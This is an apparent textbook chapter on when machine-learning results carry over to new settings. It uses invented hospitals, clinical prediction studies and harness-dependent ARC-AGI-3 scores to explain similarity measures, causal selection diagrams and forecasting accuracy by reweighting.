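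In Kou's second example, a program for university admissions is equally accurate for different racial groups, and its authors claim that using it will make admissions fairer. A replication also finds equal accuracy. Kou counts the claim about fairness as not replicated, since equalising a statistic may do little for fairness or even harm it. Strictly speaking, the replication did not test that claim. For the same reason, an accuracy of 0.80 at hospital B would support the claim about accuracy but wouldn't show that the model frees any beds.

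### A benchmark score with the harness left out

Software is easy to forget when listing the conditions a claim covers. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an AI system has to work out the rules by playing. A language model plays through a harness, a program that sends it the state of the game, passes on its moves, and controls what it can still see of earlier turns. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

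On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can go on using earlier work. The two best scores came from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, but even at equal effort the gap is never less than about 36 points:

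| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affects both the score and how much the score depends on reasoning effort. On the Standard harness, the best and worst effort settings are 45 points apart, but on the Provider Adapter they are about 3 points apart. Someone who had used only the Standard harness might conclude that reasoning effort matters a great deal in these games, but that conclusion would not carry over to the Provider Adapter.

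The claim "GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" is therefore incomplete, although OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score this way in its opening. The Standard result refutes the claim for any tolerance below 37 points if the claim covers any harness, but is irrelevant if the claim covers only the Provider Adapter. If the claim doesn't specify the harness, its defenders can choose the reading that suits them after seeing the results.

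Comparisons between models can also mislead when the models use different harnesses. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's launch coverage had made the same comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

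OpenAI had already shown that Sol's score depended heavily on the harness. In the experiment reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

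The right harness depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and defended standardised settings as a way to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. OpenAI recommends the other settings because they match how people use its models in its own products. A buyer choosing between providers and a developer already committed to OpenAI could reasonably rely on different scores. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, each with its harness clearly labelled.

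### Does a model used in one place need to transfer?

A hospital that builds a model for its own patients may not care whether it works elsewhere. Futoma and colleagues describe an imaginary specialist hospital whose system identifies patients at high risk of a contagious infection. A study there shows that the system helps staff prevent outbreaks. A rural partner hospital adopts it and gets poor results, because training had implicitly fitted the system to the specialist hospital's antibiotic policy, which the rural hospital lacks. Futoma and colleagues don't see this as a reason for the specialist hospital to stop using the system.

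They add that requiring transfer can do harm. Details of local practice are often highly predictive, so a system that must work everywhere may lose accuracy at each site. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) provides some support from intensive care, where simple models trained only on local data often did better than complex models trained elsewhere. But in the same study, models of low and medium complexity carried over better between hospitals than highly complex ones, so local usefulness and transfer don't always conflict.

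Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. They cite a model of the risk of dying in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average c-statistic was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. A hospital that knew only the average would have little idea whether the model would work for its own patients. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that hospitals test any model locally before introducing it.

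In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model before using it and regularly afterwards. The hospital can first run the model in silent mode, comparing its predictions with actual outcomes but not using them to guide care. They write that one would have to question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

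De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) make the most sweeping version of the objection in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, with their thesis of radical contextuality. They hold that a model depends on an organisation and a moment, and that "it is not transferable". They argue that predictions influence decisions, decisions change the affected people and institutions, and developers train the next model on data from this changed situation. They concede that large pre-trained models carry general features of images and language from one use to another, and they exempt scientific uses such as predicting protein structures. But they think a public office needs its model to work on its own cases next month and should not reject it merely because it lacks scientific generality.

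De Unánue and Sobrino's argument shows that nobody should take transfer for granted, which is weaker than showing that it does not happen. They describe their paper as programmatic and leave the case studies to future work. In one example that Van Calster and colleagues give, discrimination, at least, carried over fairly well. Several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer were tested at 17 centres in seven countries. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and 10% at the others, yet the models' c-statistics were 0.90 to 0.95 at the specialist centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

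A good reply to the weaker objection, that a model used in one place needn't work in another, is that the context can change even within one place. A hospital's model, like the spam filter, is for cases outside its test set. Those cases are next year's patients, and the population, treatments and record-keeping may all have changed by then. Van Calster and colleagues describe models of acute kidney injury that researchers built from the 2003 records of US veterans' hospitals and tested on patients admitted up to 2012. The c-statistic stayed at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

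The objectors largely accept this. Futoma and colleagues require any system in clinical use to keep working over time at its own site, Youssef and colleagues want repeated tests for the same reason, and De Unánue and Sobrino insist that tests of such models follow chronological order. Local use therefore reduces the need for a model to transfer but doesn't remove it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) also recommends matching the test to the intended use. Tests on local and later patients may establish performance at one institution, but tests at other institutions become particularly important when the model will be used beyond it.

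But this reply does not mean that a local model must work at other hospitals. Conditions usually differ less from one year to the next at the same hospital than they do between hospitals, and the specialist hospital might keep its antibiotic policy for decades. The failure at the rural hospital refutes a claim about hospitals like these two, but not a claim about the specialist hospital's own patients. It also shows staff at the specialist hospital that the system depends on the policy, so they know to update the system if the policy ends.

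Frequent testing weakens the reply further. If a hospital checks its model every month, the result only has to hold until the next check. If it also retrains the model each time, the trained model no longer has to carry over, and the hospital relies on a claim about its method instead. The hospital still depends somewhat on transfer, because staff must treat patients before the outcomes used to check the model are known.

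Poor performance next year may also mean that the model worked. If staff respond to a warning and prevent the event, the prediction will be wrong, and Van Calster and colleagues note that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. At hospital A, every early discharge that staff arranged because the model predicted a long stay would count as an error. This fall in accuracy would not refute the original claim, which assumed that staff do not act on the predictions. A test in silent mode, where staff do not see the predictions, keeps to that assumption.

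Hospital A's developers claimed an accuracy of at least 0.75 at comparable hospitals, so a lower accuracy at hospital B would count against the claim if B is comparable. If the claim had covered only hospital A's own patients over the next year, hospital B's results could not have refuted it, though they might have revealed what the model depends on.

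## Judging whether two contexts are similar

A second invented hospital, B, wants to use hospital A's model. At B, 40% of patients have surgery and 60% are medical patients, compared with 70% and 30% at A. A poor result at B would count against the developers' claim only if B is comparable to A. Both hospitals have surgical and medical wards and record what staff learn when a patient is admitted. They differ in their mix of patients, their staff and the colour of their walls. Someone has to decide which of these similarities and differences matter.

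### Similar in which respects

In his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (not the Goodman who classified types of reproducibility) considers what it could mean for two things to be similar. If sharing one property is enough, everything is similar to everything else, but if they must share all their properties, no two things are similar.

Counting shared properties doesn't help either. Goodman treats a property as the class of things that have it. If the world contained only three hospitals, any two of them would share two classes, the one containing just that pair and the one containing all three. With n things in the world, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so by this count all pairs are equally similar.

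If we count only the important properties, our judgment of similarity will depend on who is comparing and why. At an airport, the pilot cares about the weight of the bags and the passengers care about their destination, so they may disagree about which two bags are most alike. In another of Goodman's examples, one glass contains water, another contains colourless hydrochloric acid, and a third contains water with a drop of red dye. The first two look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third because both are drinkable.

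Goodman concludes that "is similar to" works as "little more than a blank to be filled". Once we specify how two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes superfluous. To say that two hospitals are similar in having surgical wards is only to say that both have surgical wards. This is a problem for philosophers who wanted similarity to explain something, but it does little harm to a claim about a model, because Hospital A's developers can replace the word "comparable" with a list of conditions.

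Goodman also suggests that the list should come from the theory under test. He argues that whether a second experiment repeats the first depends on that theory, so we need at least part of a theory before we can recognise a repetition. The developers' theory is that what staff know on admission predicts a long stay in much the same way at other hospitals. According to this theory, the colour of the walls is irrelevant, but the way staff arrange discharges may matter.

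Similarity is therefore relative to a claim but not arbitrary. Although the developers choose what to predict, their opinion doesn't determine which factors affect it. If discharge arrangements influence how long patients stay, a list of relevant factors that omits them is wrong.

### The reference class problem

The same difficulty arises when we ask how reliable a model is for a single case, because reliability is a success rate over a class of cases. An 85-year-old surgical patient at hospital A belongs to the class of all patients, for whom the model's accuracy was 0.84, and to the class of surgical patients, for whom it was 0.90. The patient also belongs to the class of surgical patients over 80, for whom the accuracy may be different. This is the reference class problem, in which each case belongs to many classes with different success rates and nothing about the case itself determines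 which class is the right one.

Always choosing the narrowest class doesn't work, because a narrow class may contain too few cases to estimate accuracy precisely. If the test included only twelve surgical patients over 80 and the true accuracy for them were 0.90, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The narrowest possible class contains only the current patient, so it has no success rate until that patient's outcome is known.

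Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe Buijsman's proposal that a process need only be reliable over a local range of circumstances. A similarity metric determines the range, which must be large enough to ensure that the link between input and output is not an accident. This requirement is sensible, but choosing a metric raises the same difficulty as choosing a class did. Hospital B could be grouped with the other hospitals in its region, with those that use the same brand of record-keeping system, or with those that have mostly medical patients. The model's average accuracy could differ between these groups, so its accuracy in one of them may be a poor guide to its accuracy at B.

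### Telling the hospitals apart by their patients

One way to judge similarity is to compare the inputs in the two contexts. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of ways to show that a model is safe enough for its intended use, describes similar contexts as difficult to identify. One open challenge it lists is how to measure similarity meaningfully in high-dimensional spaces, where each case consists of many numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the hundreds of entries in a medical record.

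Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, compare two contexts by pooling their patients and fitting a classifier, which they call a membership model, to predict which context each patient came from. If its predictions are barely better than chance, the two groups are similar in the variables it uses.

The usual score for such a classifier is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of A's patients that the classifier correctly assigns to A against the share of B's patients that it wrongly assigns to A, as the cut-off for assigning a patient to A varies. The AUC is the probability that a random patient from A gets a higher score for belonging to A than a random patient from B, with ties counting as half. This is the c-statistic again, with the hospital in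 place of the medical outcome. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

Suppose the classifier knows only whether a patient is surgical or medical. It gives surgical patients the higher score for belonging to A, since A has more of them. If we draw one patient from each hospital, the probability that A's patient is surgical and B's is medical is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the classifier then ranks the pair correctly. The reverse happens with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the ranking is wrong. In the remaining 46% of cases both patients are of the same type, which is a tie. So

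AUC = 0.42 + 0.46/2 = 0.65.

The total variation distance describes the same difference more directly. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

½ × (|0.70 − 0.40| + |0.30 − 0.60|) = 0.30.

This means 30 of every 100 patients at B would have to move from the medical to the surgical group for B's mix to match A's. For a single input with two values, the AUC of the best classifier is always ½ plus half the total variation distance, so either figure can be calculated from the other. The distance also limits how much the input shift alone can change the model's accuracy, but the model's separate accuracies for surgical and medical patients allow a more precise prediction of that change.

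Adding inputs can raise the AUC of the best possible classifier but cannot lower it, so 0.65 is a minimum. The rise can be large when the data have many dimensions. Suppose two hospitals record 100 independent, normally distributed measurements, and each is on average 0.2 standard deviations higher at one hospital than at the other. The best classifier has an AUC of 0.56 with one of these measurements and 0.92 with all 100, whether or not the measurements are related to how long patients stay. If every record number began with the hospital's initial, which has no effect on recovery, the AUC would be 1.00.

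Choosing the classifier's inputs therefore means deciding which respects matter, as Goodman's argument implies. Debray and colleagues say that a membership model should include at least the original model's predictors and the outcome. *External Validation of a Clinical Prediction Tool* (2025), which concerns manual therapy for jaw disorders, also includes characteristics such as age and sex. Because the AUC depends on the inputs, 0.65 in one study may indicate a greater difference than 0.70 in another.

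### Unlike patients, better predictions

A high AUC has no obvious implication for the result, even when the inputs are well chosen. Debray and colleagues tried their method on a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein, from seven patient characteristics and a blood test called D-dimer. They developed the model on 1,295 patients in primary care and applied it to three other samples.

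| Sample | Setting | Patients with a clot | Membership c-statistic | Model's c-statistic | Predicted risks on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Primary care | 22% | – | 0.79 | Correct by construction |
| Validation 1 | Primary care | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | Too high |
| Validation 2 | Primary care | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | About right |
| Validation 3 | Secondary care | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | Too low |

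The thrombosis model ranked patients worst in the first validation sample, even though the membership model could barely distinguish that sample from the development sample. It ranked patients better in the two less similar samples than in the development sample. Debray and colleagues expected this improvement because the predicted risks in those two samples were more spread out, and patients who differ more are easier to rank. The fall from 0.79 to 0.76 could be due to chance, but the rise to 0.85 is too large for that.

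*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a model that predicts death among hospital patients with cirrhosis, a liver disease. The model had an AUC of 0.815 for 7,239 patients at 115 centres and 0.859 for 28,670 US veterans. The veterans were 96% men, and their age profile and severity of disease differed from those of the first group. According to the review, calibration and clinical thresholds still need checking in groups such as women and younger patients.

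A high membership c-statistic therefore doesn't predict failure. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (2024) pairs it with the model's own c-statistic. High values of both indicate that the model still discriminated well despite large differences between the two groups of patients. This helps to interpret a test after it has been run. Before the test, the membership c-statistic shows only how different the patients are, and those differences may make the model's task easier.

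### Maximum mean discrepancy

A measure of distance can replace the classifier. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) calls measures of this kind a popular approach and defines the best known of them, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let X be a randomly chosen case from context P and Y a randomly chosen case from context Q. Take every function f in a restricted class, compute its average value in each context, and find the largest difference that any of these functions produces:

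MMD(P, Q) = sup over f of (E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)]).

E stands for an average, and "sup" for the largest difference or, if no function attains it, the value that the differences approach. The choice of f must be restricted because multiplying a function by a thousand would also multiply the difference by a thousand.

In practice nobody has to search through the functions. A kernel k(x, y) is a formula that gives a number for how alike two cases are, and it also determines the class of functions. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the resulting formula as

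MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)],

where X and X′ are two independent cases from P, and Y and Y′ are two independent cases from Q. In words, the squared distance is the average likeness within the first context, plus the average likeness within the second, minus twice the average likeness between the two. If cases from different contexts are as alike as cases from the same context, the distance is zero.

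For hospitals A and B, let the kernel be 1 if two patients are both surgical or both medical, and 0 otherwise. Two random patients from A match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two from B match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.46. Therefore

MMD² = 0.58 − 2 × 0.46 + 0.52 = 0.18,

and the MMD is about 0.42. Suppose we decide instead that a surgical and a medical patient are half alike, so that the kernel is ½ for such a pair. The MMD falls to 0.30, although neither hospital has changed. The kernel expresses a judgement about which patients are alike, so this method also depends on someone's choice of what matters.

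The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), is a common choice for cases described by many numbers. It is near 1 for cases close together and near 0 for cases far apart. The bandwidth σ determines what counts as close, and researchers often set it to the median distance between pairs of observations. The Gaussian kernel is "characteristic", which means that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This guarantee applies only to the true distributions of the variables compared, so the contexts can still differ in variables that nobody recorded, and a finite sample may be too small to reveal a real difference.

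According to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), the standard MMD test rejects the hypothesis that two distributions are the same if the estimated distance between them exceeds a critical value. With thirty patients from each hospital, the test might miss a large difference, and with a million it might detect a trivial one, so failing to reject the hypothesis is not evidence that the distributions are similar. To show that two hospitals are similar, the developers would have to choose the largest distance they are willing to ignore, which can't be determined from the data, and then show that the true distance is smaller.

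### When the patients match and the outcomes do not

An AUC of 0.65 and a total variation distance of 0.30 describe an input shift, a difference in how often each kind of patient occurs. They cannot detect a relation shift, a difference in how the outcome depends on the inputs, because neither calculation uses the outcome. Both values would be unchanged even if every surgical patient at B stayed a week longer than a similar patient at A.

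Two more invented hospitals, C and D, each have 70% surgical and 30% medical patients. With ward type as the only input, the AUC is 0.50 and the total variation distance and the MMD are both zero. Half of the medical patients at each hospital stay more than five days. But 30% of surgical patients stay that long at C and 50% at D, because D has no rehabilitation clinic to send them to. A model that learned at C that surgical patients usually leave within five days would do no better than chance on surgical patients at D, even though the two hospitals have identical input distributions.

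Adding the outcome to the membership model, as Debray and colleagues do, partly solves this. The best classifier that uses both a patient's ward type and whether the stay was long distinguishes C from D with an AUC of 0.59. However, the AUC doesn't show how the hospitals differ. Suppose hospital E has the same rates of long stays as C on each type of ward, but only 52% of its patients are surgical. The best classifier for distinguishing C from E also has an AUC of 0.59. A model from C that predicts a short stay for every surgical patient would be correct for 70% of surgical patients at E but only 50% at D.

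In the thrombosis study, for example, the average and spread of predicted risk were almost the same in the first validation sample as in the development sample. Judged by the model's inputs, the patients were nearly the same. But only 16% of those in the validation sample had a clot, compared with 22% in the development sample. The actual odds of a clot were about 40% lower than the model predicted, a gap too large to be due to chance. Either the outcome depended on the recorded characteristics in a different way, or the patients differed in some unrecorded characteristic. The membership c-statistic was only 0.56, even though the membership model included the outcome.

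Debray and colleagues conclude that this sample tested reproducibility rather than transportability, and that lowering all the predictions by a constant amount on the log-odds scale would correct the model. That conclusion is reasonable if the model is used to rank patients. But a clinic that relied on the predicted risks themselves would have found them substantially wrong, even though this sample looked the most like the original.

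Another drawback of including the outcome is that it requires data on patients at the new hospital whose outcomes are already known. Anyone who has that data can run the model on the same patients and measure its accuracy directly.

### Marking where the mechanisms may differ

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced the selection diagram, which shows where two contexts may differ in how outcomes arise. The researcher starts with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The researcher then adds a node, S, and draws an arrow from S to each variable that may arise differently in the two contexts. Leaving out an arrow from S to a variable means assuming that the variable depends on its direct causes in the same way in both contexts.

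In the simplest diagram for hospitals A and B, the type of ward influences the length of stay, and S points only to the type of ward:

S → type of ward → length of stay.

The hospitals may then have different shares of surgical patients, but a surgical patient has the same probability of a long stay at both. Let w be the type of ward. The share of long stays at B is

P_B(long) = Σ P_A(long | w) × P_B(w),

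where the sum runs over the two types of ward. The first factor comes from A's records. The second requires only B's patient mix, which is available without following a single patient at B until discharge. The diagram therefore specifies which knowledge can come from the original context and which must come from the new one.

If S also points to discharge arrangements, and these influence the length of stay, the first factor may differ between the hospitals. This is a relation shift, so A's records can't replace B's unless the model accounts for discharge arrangements. More generally, the relation stays the same if the model's inputs block every path in the diagram from S to the outcome.

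Drawing the diagram can reveal paths that are easy to overlook. Suppose the severity of an illness influences both whether surgeons operate and how long the patient stays, and the records don't include severity. If B's surgeons operate only on mild cases while A's operate on everybody, surgical patients at B will leave sooner than those at A. This can happen even if each patient would stay equally long at either hospital. The type of ward no longer blocks the path from S, because surgical patients at the two hospitals differ in severity.

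The direction of causation also matters. A test might be positive for 90% of people with an infection and 10% of people without it. At a clinic where half the patients are infected, a patient who tests positive has a 90% chance of being infected. At a clinic where one patient in ten is infected, the chance is only 50%. The test works the same way at both clinics, but because infection causes the positive result rather than the other way round, a different infection rate changes what the result implies. Comparing inputs would show that positive results are rarer at the second clinic (18% rather than 50%), but not that they imply a lower chance of infection.

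Selection diagrams are limited because someone has to decide which arrows to draw. Data from A alone can't justify leaving out an arrow from S, because leaving it out assumes that B works the same way in that respect. The arrows also don't show how large a difference is, so the diagram looks the same whether patients at B go home an hour later than at A or a week later. Grote and colleagues warn that causal methods for predicting such shifts have been proven to work only under stylised conditions, and that knowledge of the causes is often incomplete.

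If the new context already has outcomes, researchers can check for a relation shift by fitting the same type of model in both contexts and comparing the coefficients, which are the weights on each input. Debray and colleagues did this for the thrombosis samples, but found no clear way to summarise the differences or judge how much they mattered. A context may also have too few of the relevant cases to show whether the relation has changed. In the second validation sample, for example, hardly anyone took oral contraceptives, and the fitted coefficient for contraceptive use was −7.02 with a standard error of 58.62, which is too imprecise for a useful comparison.

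### Asking people who know the setting

Experts can consider factors that appear in neither hospital's records, and they can do so before any outcomes are available. Someone who works on a ward, for example, may know about the missing rehabilitation clinic without any statistics. Debray and colleagues, whose own method is statistical, say that clinical expertise "remains paramount" because important predictors may be missing from a model.

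Expert judgement is most useful when it follows written rules, because readers can then see exactly where any disagreement lies. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, a review of models for traumatic brain injury, used a rubric to sort validation studies by how closely they were related to the original study. A study was "moderately related" if its setting differed, such as the country or type of ward. It was "distantly related" if it had different rules for including patients, or assessed the outcome differently or at a different time. Under this rubric, a change in how researchers define and measure the outcome counts as more serious than a change of country.

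Judging the thrombosis samples by their setting gives a different answer from the membership model. The third validation sample differs most in setting, because it is the only one from secondary care, where patients have usually been referred by another doctor. According to the membership model, the second sample is slightly further from the development sample than the third is, possibly in part because only 46% of its patients had an abnormal D-dimer result, compared with 69% in the development sample. The predicted risks were too low in the third sample and about right in the second, so the setting was the better guide for those two. But the predicted risks were too high in the first sample, even though it came from primary care like the development sample. Three samples are too few to show which method is better in general.

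The factors should follow from how people will use the model. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, for which robustness to changes in the weather means more than robustness to changes in image contrast. For hospital A's model, a list might look like this:

| Factor | Why it could matter | How to check it before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of surgical patients | The model is less accurate for medical patients | Admission statistics |
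| Recording on admission | The same entry could mean different things | Compare the forms and ask the staff who fill them in |
| Choice of patients for surgery | Surgical patients could be more or less ill than at A | Ask surgeons at both hospitals |
| Discharge arrangements | The same patient could stay longer | Ask ward staff about rehabilitation places and weekend discharges |

Experts can overlook factors too. The diagnostic network relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions, and the doctors had no reason to think the marks would affect a computer's diagnosis. Knowing medicine doesn't mean knowing what a model has learned, so people who know the model need to contribute to the list of factors as well. Experts may also judge similarity differently once they know the result.

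In practice, researchers often choose the second context for convenience. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024) observes that most external validations use data that already exist or are easy to collect locally, so they often test a model in only one specific setting. A hospital whose data are available may not be similar in the respects that matter.

### The extrapolator's circle

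All of these methods require some knowledge of the new context, and sometimes they require the knowledge that the transfer was supposed to provide. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. For example, researchers study rats to learn whether a substance causes cancer in humans. They can rely on the results only if rats and humans are alike in the ways that matter for this effect. But to establish that, they seem to need to know already how the substance affects humans, in which case they wouldn't need to study rats.

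One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Steel calls this simple induction. Trott objects that it makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least. Developers at hospital A who had never asked about hospital B's patients would have no reason for doubt, so they would be better justified in sending the model to B than developers who had looked up B's patient mix.

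Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the stages by which a cause produces its effect in the context they can study. They then compare the two contexts only at the stages where significant differences are likely. If any difference at earlier stages would have to show up at a later one, they need to compare only the later stage. If that stage is the same in both contexts, they can infer that the earlier stages are sufficiently alike.

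Steel's main example is aflatoxins, toxic compounds that caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Experiments on people would be unethical, so researchers had to decide whether humans are more like rats or more like mice. How the body processes a compound often determines whether it causes cancer, so they compared how the three species process aflatoxin. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice were extremely effective at making the compound harmless, while rats and humans were not. The researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, without tracing the whole path from aflatoxin to cancer in humans.

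For hospitals A and B, the path starts with the patient's illness, continues through the choice of treatment and the admission records, and ends with recovery and discharge. Surgical wounds probably heal at about the same rate at both hospitals. The hospitals are more likely to differ in how they choose patients for surgery, record admissions and arrange discharge, so the developers can concentrate on those steps. They can also compare a late stage of the path by looking at the share of surgical patients and the share of medical patients who stay more than five days. B may publish these shares as routine statistics. Comparing such shares would have revealed the difference between hospitals C and D without anyone running the model.

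The solution works only if researchers correctly identify the stages where important differences can arise, and they may lack the background knowledge to do so. A late stage is informative only if earlier differences can't cancel each other out. If B selected healthier patients for surgery but discharged them more slowly, its share of long stays could match A's while the model made different errors. The evidence may also be indirect. In the aflatoxin research, the human liver cells came from laboratory dishes and the rat cells came from living animals. Trott points out that a sceptic would also want to compare the human cells with rat cells in dishes.

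Trott also doubts whether process tracing works as well for social systems, where mechanisms are harder to define and less stable. Steel himself discusses an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed two rice harvests a year. At first most villagers benefited. Then the faster schedule made it worthwhile for landowners to rent harvesting machines, and poorer villagers lost wages. An accurate account of the village before the project would have been wrong afterwards. Hospitals are social systems too. If staff at B start planning beds around the model's predictions, the discharge arrangements that the developers compared may no longer exist a year later.

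The circle is less of a problem for machine learning than for toxicology when a direct test is possible. Nobody can ethically give people aflatoxin, but hospital B can run the model in silent mode and check its predictions after patients go home. To interpret such a test, the developers only need to know whether B meets the conditions in their claim, not whether the model will succeed there. The circle is just as much of a problem as in toxicology when people must rely on a model before outcomes exist, such as for next year's patients or during an outbreak of a new disease.

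### Why success cannot define similarity

Defining two contexts as similar whenever the result transfers between them would make the test of robustness circular. It would avoid the need for lists, kernels and diagrams, but by definition the model could never fail in a similar context.

If similar contexts were defined as those where the result holds, the claim that a result holds in all similar contexts would mean only that it holds in all contexts where it holds. Suppose the model's accuracy at B turns out to be 0.60. By this definition B was not similar, so the result at B doesn't count against the claim, and neither would an accuracy of 0.10. Passing a test that the claim can't fail provides no evidence for the claim. Goodman makes a related complaint about philosophers' use of similarity, which he thinks often "require[s] for its explanation just what it purports to explain".

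Debray and colleagues judge how related the datasets are separately from how well the model performs, but *A Permutation Method to Assess Heterogeneity in External Validation* combines the two steps. It compares the model's performance in the two datasets and also uses the resulting p-value to measure how similar they are. This is a legitimate way to detect that something differs. But if a developer then dismissed a poor result because the low p-value showed that the populations were different, the reasoning would be circular, because the p-value depends on that result.

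Evidence from other models' performance doesn't have this defect. If five earlier models carried over from hospital A to hospital B, that is some reason to think the hospitals are alike in ways that matter for a sixth. The sixth model could still fail, and that failure would count against its robustness.

If the model fails at hospital B because of an unusual discharge policy, the developers should add that policy to their list of conditions. This narrows their claim about where the model works, so they need to test the new claim at hospitals that meet the longer list.

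The developers therefore need to write down their conditions before they see any results from B. Suppose the hospitals that have asked for the model have between 30% and 80% surgical patients, and the developers decide to cover all of them. Hospital B, with 40%, is within this range, despite the AUC of 0.65. The developers also require that staff record the same information on admission and count days in the same way. They set no condition on discharge arrangements, because they want to offer the model to hospitals with different policies. If B meets these conditions, an expected accuracy below 0.75 there refutes the claim, even if the accuracy is low because B has nowhere to send patients for rehabilitation.

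## Reasoning forward: predicting performance in the new context

Hospital B meets the developers' conditions, so their claim covers it. Before anyone runs the model there, the developers can work out how accurate it should be. If there is no relation shift between the hospitals, hospital A's results and B's patient mix are enough for a forecast. Reasoning forward in this way takes four steps:

1. List the conditions that the original result depends on.
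2. Find out which of them hold in the new context.
3. Derive the result that the new context should show, with its uncertainty.
4. Write the forecast down before the test.

A forecast makes the test more informative. An accuracy of 0.90 at hospital B would satisfy the claim of at least 0.75. But if the developers had predicted 0.78, that result would also show that they had misunderstood something about the model or the hospital.

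### The assumptions behind a forecast

The formula M(F) ∧ A → I, used earlier to identify what a failure refutes, also applies when reasoning forward. If the scores M(F) are sound and the assumptions A are true, the conclusion I follows. To find the assumptions, Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a four-step procedure from educational testing. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, specify conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They then repeat the procedure with the narrower conclusion.

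The most limited conclusion generalises from a measured score to the expected score on the same distribution. This is valid if the test cases are i.i.d., numerous enough and independent of the model. If hospital A's test meets these conditions, the developers can expect an accuracy of about 0.84 for other patients from the same population, but they can't conclude anything about accuracy at hospital B.

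Extrapolating to other contexts requires two more conditions. First, scores must be similar across relevant alternative problems and data distributions. Second, scores on one metric must be informative about scores on other relevant metrics. For ImageNet, the second condition holds only in part. Different metrics rank models in largely the same order, but the gaps between models shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per photograph.

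The first condition is of little use for a forecast because it almost restates the conclusion. To know that scores are similar across hospitals, the developers would need scores from other hospitals, and they have none. The condition is also stricter than their claim, which allows accuracy to fall by 0.09. It is more useful to assume that the model is equally accurate for surgical patients at A and B, and likewise for medical patients. This can be true even if the overall scores differ, and the developers can use it to calculate the difference.

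Existing evidence may force researchers to narrow a conclusion before they run any new test. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 submitted models predicted six outcomes in the lives of American 15-year-olds from a survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and only 0.03 for a lay-off. But another study, of people in their forties, reached 0.53 for hourly wages, which is evidence against the claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, especially for young people from marginalised groups.

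### Reweighting the original result

If the model's accuracy within each group of patients stays the same, its overall accuracy in a new context is

Σ (accuracy for group g in the original context) × (share of group g in the new context),

where the sum runs over all the groups. For hospital B, this gives

0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.78.

The developers should therefore expect accuracy to be 0.06 lower at hospital B than at hospital A, even though the model would make the same prediction for a given patient at either hospital. They can calculate this without outcome data from B.

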